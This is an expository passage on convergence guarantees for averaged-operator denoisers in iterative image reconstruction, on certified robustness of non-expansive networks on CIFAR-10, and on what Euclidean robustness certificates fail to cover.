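Here D is a trained denoising network. If D is unconstrained, the images can diverge, and even a non-expansive D can make them alternate forever. Sherry and colleagues therefore build D as an averaged operator, which means that for some α between 0 and 1

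D(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·N(x), with N non-expansive.

The fitting step is an explicit Euler step down the convex potential E, so it is averaged if τ is below the largest safe step size. Since a composition of averaged operators is averaged, one full repetition is an averaged operator T, with its own α and N.

Let p be a fixed point of T, an image that T leaves unchanged. Then N leaves p unchanged too, and expanding the square gives

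‖T(x) − p‖² = (1 − α)·‖x − p‖² + α·‖N(x) − p‖² − α(1 − α)·‖x − N(x)‖².

Because N is non-expansive, ‖N(x) − p‖ is at most ‖x − p‖. Also, T(x) − x equals α·(N(x) − x). Therefore

‖T(x) − p‖² ≤ ‖x − p‖² − ((1 − α)/α)·‖T(x) − x‖².

Each repetition reduces the squared distance to p by a fixed multiple of the squared change in the image. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so the changes shrink to zero. The images stay within a fixed distance of p, so a subsequence converges to some image q. Since the changes shrink to zero and T is continuous, q is also a fixed point. The distance to q never increases and becomes arbitrarily small, so the whole sequence converges to q.

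The argument assumes that a fixed point exists. One way to ensure this is to clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each repetition. Clipping is also an averaged operator, and the combined map then has a fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

In a stack of convex potential layers, α grows with depth. Ten layers that each take half the largest step (α = 1/2) guarantee only α = 10/11 for the network. To guarantee α = 1/2 for the whole network, each layer could take only 1/11 of the largest step. Another option, which gives any α at any depth, is to build a non-expansive network with full steps and take a weighted average of its input and output.

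Sherry and colleagues tested their denoiser, an averaged network with 369,280 weights, on 200 photographs with strong artificial noise. It performed about as well as DnCNN, a standard unconstrained network with 670,531 weights, so the convergence guarantee did not visibly reduce image quality in this test. When they applied each network repeatedly to the same image, DnCNN diverged and their denoiser converged. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm settles on one image, but how closely this image resembles the original depends on how well the denoiser has learned.

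On CIFAR-10, a network with non-expansive residual blocks classified 84.2% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 90.2% for an unconstrained network with about twice as many weights. Averaged over attacks of different sizes, the constrained network was 23.4% accurate and the unconstrained one 14.2%. After training on attacked images, the unconstrained network reached 90.1% on unperturbed images and 30.4% under attack, better than the constrained network on both measures but without any guarantee. The constrained network's certificate was also incomplete, because its theorem covers only the residual blocks. K would still have to include the norms of the linear layers between and after them.

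### What a certificate does not cover

A Euclidean certificate offers little protection against small changes to every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so brightening each by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.01·√3072, or 0.55, which exceeds all three standard radii. A radius of 36/255 covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.65/255, less than one brightness step, but it also covers a change of 36 steps to a single value if the others stay fixed.

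Changes that seem minor to a person can also be large in Euclidean distance. If a white line one pixel wide runs from top to bottom of a black 32 × 32 colour image, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 192 values by 1. This perturbation has length 13.9, more than 30 times the largest standard radius. Certificates for shifts, rotations or changes in lighting need a different measure of distance.

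A certified prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images, so it can exclude wrong predictions, but a user with a new image cannot tell from the radius whether the prediction is correct. Stability can also cause errors. If the only sign of disease in a scan is a faint spot that changes the image by a distance of 0.2, a network with a certified radius of 0.28 for that scan must give the same answer with and without the spot, so at least one of those answers is wrong.
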